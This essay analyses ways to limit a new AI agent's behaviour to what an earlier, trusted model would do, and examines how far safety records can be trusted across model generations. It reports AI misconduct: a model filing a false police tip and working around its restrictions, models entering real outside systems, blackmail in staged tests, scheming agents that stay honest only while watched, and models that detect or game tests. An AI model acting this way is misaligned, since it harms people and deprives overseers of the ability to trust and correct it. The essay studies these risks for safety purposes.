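Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling abstains too often and that attackers can manipulate it. They used output probabilities from small Qwen models to represent safe models, and altered those probabilities to simulate models under an attacker's control. When most of the models were safe, consensus sampling abstained in about 72% of runs and returned a safe model's output in only 20%. When the unsafe models colluded, it abstained in 83% of runs and returned a safe model's output in 1.5%.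 Excluding abstentions, safe models wrote roughly 72% of the answers in the first case and 9% in the second.

These figures don't contradict the theorem, because Cui and colleagues recorded which model wrote each answer, and an unsafe model can write a harmless answer. Consensus sampling is designed to release an unsafe model's output when the safe models would have been about as likely to produce it. The abstention rate is the more worrying result for a company, though the experiment used simulated attackers and so doesn't measure how often two real generations of models would disagree.

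The alternative in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* never abstains. If every attempt fails, it releases one of the outputs it rejected. In the same simulations, a safe model wrote the output in 83% of runs, and in 68% under collusion. The paper treats the extra risk as negligible in its proof because repeated failure should be rare, but it isn't rare when the overlap is small. With the 0.7% overlap in the example above and ten attempts, the method would release a rejected output about 94% of the time. For an email unlike anything the earlier model has seen, abstaining lets a person decide, which seems better than releasing a rejected output.

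### What carries over to an office agent

A computer can check whether a text matches a novel or whether a sequence breaks the rules of a design problem, and it could count double payments in the same way. It can't count disasters of a kind that hasn't happened yet, or leaks that nobody has noticed.

If the records contain no harm, the estimate from Prinster and colleagues' calculation depends entirely on the imaginary worst-case record. With 50,000 clean tasks and a largest weight of 100, the estimate is $100/50{,}100$, or about one task in 500. To reach one in 10,000 with the same weight, the company would need about a million clean tasks. The term for sensitivity to single records, $\varepsilon$, also matters more when the limit is this low. An $\varepsilon$ of 1%, which raised a 2% limit to 3%, would raise a limit of one in 10,000 to about one in 100.

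Anchored Decoding and consensus sampling don't need a count of past harm, but the company has to choose the budget or the number of attempts itself.

Rejection sampling is hard to use with agents because some of their actions cannot be undone. A system can discard a draft letter or a proposed molecule and lose only computing time, but it cannot discard a payment that has already gone out. To apply a cap to a whole task this way, the system would have to run the task in a simulation and then decide whether to carry it out. That might work for a batch of invoices, but it would not work for a negotiation, where the next step depends on the supplier's actual replies.

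The cut-off version of Anchored Decoding avoids this problem and is probably the best starting point for an office agent. It adds up the logarithm of the largest possible ratio at each token and keeps the total within $K$, so no complete text can be more than $e^K$ times as likely as under the earlier model. The same sum works for a task with tools, because the environment's responses cancel out of the ratio. Setting $K$ to 4.6 nats would cap the ratio for the whole task at 100, without having to undo any steps.

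The stronger model probably could not do better work than the earlier one under such a budget. Spread over a task of 10,000 tokens, 4.6 nats is less than 0.0005 per token, about 1/200 of the smallest budget that He and colleagues tried. The cut-off version also uses up budget for the largest ratio among all possible tokens, even if the model then picks a different token. Small differences in wording between the two models could use up the budget before any important decision. A system that restricted only the choice of tool and the amount of a payment would need far fewer nats, but someone would have to decide in advance which choices matter.

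No test of these methods paired a model with its predecessor from an earlier generation or involved long agent tasks. Experiments by He and colleagues combined small models trained on open text with large models from Meta and Alibaba to generate texts of about 200 tokens. The small models were chosen for their training data rather than a record of good work. Prinster and colleagues came closer to testing successive generations, but their 14-million-parameter model changed only through further training and wrote sequences of 32 tokens. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* reports experiments on synthetic distributions and generated images, and leaves repeated interactions by agents as an open problem.

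A company could begin to fill this gap by having the stronger model work through simulated versions of last year's tasks, without access to real accounts, and then calculating how likely the earlier model would have been to take the same steps. If the better results needed only a few nats per task, a tight cap would be practical. If they needed hundreds, the company would have to choose between a cap too loose to prevent a single bad decision and one so tight that the stronger model would work much like the old one.

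## Whether the earlier model can be trusted, and for how many generations

Even a perfectly enforced cap is only as reassuring as the company's estimate of how often the earlier model causes serious harm. The office agent's 50,000 tasks without serious harm are weak evidence about rare disasters.

If every task carries the same independent chance $p$ of serious harm, the chance of getting through $n$ tasks without any is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This drops to 5% when $pn$ reaches $\ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, a clean record therefore supports only the claim that

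$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 50,000 tasks, the limit is 60 in a million. Under a cap of 100, the stronger model could do serious harm in 0.6% of its tasks. To support a rate below one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean tasks, which would take this office 60 years. A service with a million tasks a day would reach that number in three days, but only if someone could check every task for harm.

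Real records are weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If the company notices only one serious case in ten, the limit rises to 600 in a million. Tasks also aren't independent. A thief who breaks into the finance director's email could make hundreds of them go wrong together, so a year without a break-in is closer to one test than to 50,000. And if only 50 of the tasks were unfamiliar, the record can show only that the rate of harm on unfamiliar tasks is below about 6%.

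### Why a record might be clean

An agent may have done no harm because it is well disposed, because it lacked the skill, or because it rarely had the chance. Its rate of harm is a product:

$$p = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{opening}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{able, opening}).$$

A clean record shows only that the agent rarely had the opportunity, skill and willingness to do harm at the same time. Suppose one task in 1,000 offers a real opening for a serious fraud, and the agent has the skill to exploit one opening in ten. Then only about five of the 50,000 tasks tested its willingness to commit fraud. An agent that would commit the fraud in 10% of such cases would still have a clean record 59% of the time.

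METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a similar division in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the passage quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the report groups its findings under means, motive and opportunity.

Under a ratio cap on whole tasks, the earlier model's lack of skill also limits its successor. If the earlier model could hardly ever complete a certain break-in, its successor can't do so often either, however skilled it is. A KL budget gives much less of this protection because it hardly restrains rare events.

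A lack of openings to misbehave no longer protects the company if it gives the stronger model new permissions. The cap would then depend on what the earlier model would have done with those permissions, which nobody has seen. A good disposition in the earlier model would still protect the company, but the five tests in a year's work provide almost no evidence of whether the model has one.

### What happened when models had an opening

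Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed the danger from its own systems in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the part on misalignment, meaning aims or behavior that conflict with what the developers intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

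This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so its conclusion is an expert judgment, not a measurement. If it is right, a company that adopts one of these models as its standard should keep the cap tight. Most of the protection comes from what the model can't do, and a loose cap or a KL budget loses that protection.

An earlier model's limited ability also protects only against harm that takes skill. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and by then fairly old model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the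 instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed at the time to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

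The gap in the instructions is a good argument for a rule that doesn't need a list of forbidden acts. But if Haiku 4.5 had been the earlier model, the rule would have allowed its successor to submit false tips too, up to $c$ times as often. Anyone who checked the known record in the ten weeks before Anthropic discovered this incident would not have found it.

Openings matter even more in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. In August, Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found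 nothing else as serious.

Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. But a first scan for signs of internet access had flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts, and in most of the rest the models probably had no way to reach an outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which AISI deliberately left internet access on while testing Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of them, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 43 runs were all hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off, and the actions may have been less serious than the four break-ins. Still, an average over hundreds of millions of transcripts would have been a very poor guide to what happened in those runs.

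### An earlier model that is unsafe or too weak

The strategy assumes that the earlier model is a good standard, but one commenter in an online discussion of a related training method was reluctant to keep a new model close to a base model because the base model might be scheming (hiding harmful aims while appearing cooperative). A base model too simple to scheme might be much less capable than people, and therefore a poor guide to the work.

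A scheming office agent would complete its 50,000 tasks properly as long as it expected someone to catch it. If it found a payment system that nobody monitored, its probability of stealing might be close to 1. A cap of 10 would then not stop a successor from stealing, and would even force an honest successor to steal, as in the example of the false tax agent.

The company could choose an older and weaker model as its standard. Such a model is less likely to scheme and less likely to be able to carry out a complicated fraud, but using it also sacrifices more of the good work the new model could do. It isn't obvious how far back the company should go.

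In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Someone with that view has good reason to want the rule applied to the next model, but less reason to let that model become the standard for the one after it.

Better behavior doesn't guarantee less harm, either. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi reports Anthropic's view that the model could be both its best aligned so far and the one whose failures are most dangerous. A more capable model gets more important work and less supervision. If serious mistakes become half as common but each does ten times as much damage, expected harm is five times as high.

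### Making each generation the standard for the next

If a company kept its first office agent as the standard forever, it would eventually be limiting a very advanced model to what a very old one would have done. The natural alternative is to let each stronger model, once it has worked safely for a year, serve as the earlier model for its successor.

In a 2022 comment on "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, a reader proposed deploying AI in small steps, with slightly higher stakes, longer tasks and more autonomy each time. Each model would then face only situations slightly different from those already tested, and the previous model could help supervise it. The commenter suggested that one way to do this was to gradually increase the permitted KL divergence from a policy known to be safe.

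Small steps limit the damage done while the company is still learning. For the office agent, a small step could mean raising a payment limit from \$1,000 to \$10,000. After 1,000 payments at the new level with no bad ones, the company could be 95% confident that the rate of bad payments was below 0.3%, which would put the expected loss below \$30 a payment. If it had raised the limit to \$1 million instead, the same record would only let it conclude that the expected loss was below \$3,000 a payment.

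Another commenter agreed that gradual steps are safer but objected that a KL budget protects against a random attacker, not one that optimizes. Every safe policy may have an unsafe one close to it, because a small part of a policy's behavior can be enough to make it dangerous.

In the bank-details example, a model with a budget of 7 nats can change the account with certainty if it uses the whole budget on one email. If it spread the budget evenly over 1,000 decisions, it could raise the chance at any one of them from 1 in 1,000 to at most about 7 in 1,000. Training is a search for higher scores, so the optimizing attacker is the more realistic case. The reply is weaker against a ratio cap, which limits every action separately.

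Yudkowsky himself objected by asking what anyone could achieve by such careful steps in the six months before a less careful developer destroyed the world. The first commenter's answer was safety research, regulation and monitoring. An office can wait a year for a better negotiator, but a developer competing with others may not be willing to.

Google DeepMind used a similar idea in its 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability doesn't jump sharply while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their safeguards on each model and find the flaws before the next model makes those flaws more dangerous. Progress could still be very fast, because the assumption relates ability to computing power and research effort rather than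 to time.

Faster progress shortens each model's record. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If this cut the office agent's time in service from a year to six months, a clean record would cover 25,000 tasks, and the upper limit it supports on the failure rate would double to 120 in a million.

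### How the caps multiply

Ratio caps pass from one generation to the next by multiplication. If the second model does something at most $c$ times as often as the first, and the third at most $c$ times as often as the second, then the third does it at most $c^2$ times as often as the first. After $k$ generations,

$$p_k \le c^k\, p_0.$$

With a cap of 10, five generations allow a factor of 100,000. A disaster that the original model caused once in a million tasks could then happen in one task in ten. (KL budgets don't combine even this neatly, since a model can be close to an imitator that is close to a person and still be infinitely far from the person.)

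The table starts from a rate of one in a million and gives the highest rate each cap allows.

| Generations after the original | Cap of 2 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 8 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | no limit |
| 5 | 32 in a million | 1 in 10 | no limit |

Reaching these figures would require every generation to use its full allowance on the same kind of harm. That is unlikely for random mistakes but more likely for mistakes that raise a model's score. For example, suppliers may like the friendly replies that revealed product launch dates. If the company scores its agents partly on how suppliers respond, every generation can score higher by writing more of these replies. Leaks could then go from one task in 10,000 to every task in four generations, without any model exceeding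 a cap of 10.

To keep the total factor to 100 after five generations, a company would have to set each cap at about 2.5. But five successive selections, each keeping the best 40% by the same score, leave the best 1% of the original model's actions, as a single cap of 100 would have done in one step. Renewal helps only if new evidence lets the company reset the total factor.

### What fresh testing can restore

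A year of work without serious harm is evidence about the new model, whatever earlier models did. If it completes 50,000 tasks without serious harm, the limit returns to 60 in a million, and its successor under a cap of 10 starts at no more than 600 in a million. This is true after five generations or fifty, so testing can stop the limit from multiplying with each generation. But 50,000 tasks can't restore the original limit of one in a million, which would again take 3 million tasks without serious harm. Each additional limit also adds a chance of error. If each of five limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23%.

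The new record also comes from the stronger model with the cap in force. If the company removed the cap and made the uncapped model the next standard, that standard would have no record. The standard therefore has to be the capped system, which means keeping every older model running. If each model is half the size of its successor, all the older ones together add less computation than the newest one uses. But the capped system also keeps its limits on skill, so the company will sooner or later want to loosen them, and the old record won't cover how the system behaves after that.

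Tests can create openings for misconduct that rarely arise in ordinary work. Anthropic's alignment researchers earlier put leading models into invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and found that some took harmful actions. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In the office, if a model committed no fraud in 1,000 staged chances, that would limit its rate of fraud at such openings to 0.3%, a much tighter limit than five real chances in a year could give.

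That figure assumes that the model treats a staged opening like a real one. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that alignment tests provide weaker evidence when a model recognizes that it is being tested, and Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report. Nobody knows what share of staged frauds a model recognizes, but if it recognized 90% and behaved well in all of those, only the other 100 of the 1,000 would count, and the limit would rise to 3%.

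Repeated testing also creates a selection problem. If a model fails, its developers retrain it and test again, so the model that finally passes may have learned the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Over several generations, a company's test results could keep improving while the tests become less informative. It would help to keep some tests that never influence training, and to write new ones for each generation.

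Even honest results cover only what the tests measure, and nobody built a test for leaked launch dates. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built.

### When ability jumps

In the "AGI Ruin" exchange, a commenter distinguished abilities that improve smoothly from those that improve in jumps. A neural network that memorizes multiplication answers improves a little with each one it learns. It may later find a general method that lets it multiply far larger numbers. Tests run while it was still memorizing would have given little warning of this.

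A ratio cap on whole tasks still holds after such a jump, but it blocks nearly all of the new ability. It probably would have done this to the hacking skills that separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol. The company then has its strongest reason to raise the cap, even though its record is least informative at that point.

Anthropic's risk assessments have had this problem of expiry. In 2025, the company argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes. The February 2026 report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. By August, Anthropic was again using experience with earlier models as one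 of several arguments that its newer ones were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, but it warned that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

A favorable finding can also be correct but miss a change in ability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead.

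How abrupt a jump looks depends partly on which models one can see. As thezvi accepts, one could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a sudden step in otherwise steady progress. If Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data look more like a general acceleration. A developer could therefore use its internal versions as intermediate standards, each a modest step from the last, and test them all. The company with the office agent can't do that because it gets only the released models. If it skips a release to save money, the next model it installs may be two or three steps beyond anything it has tested.
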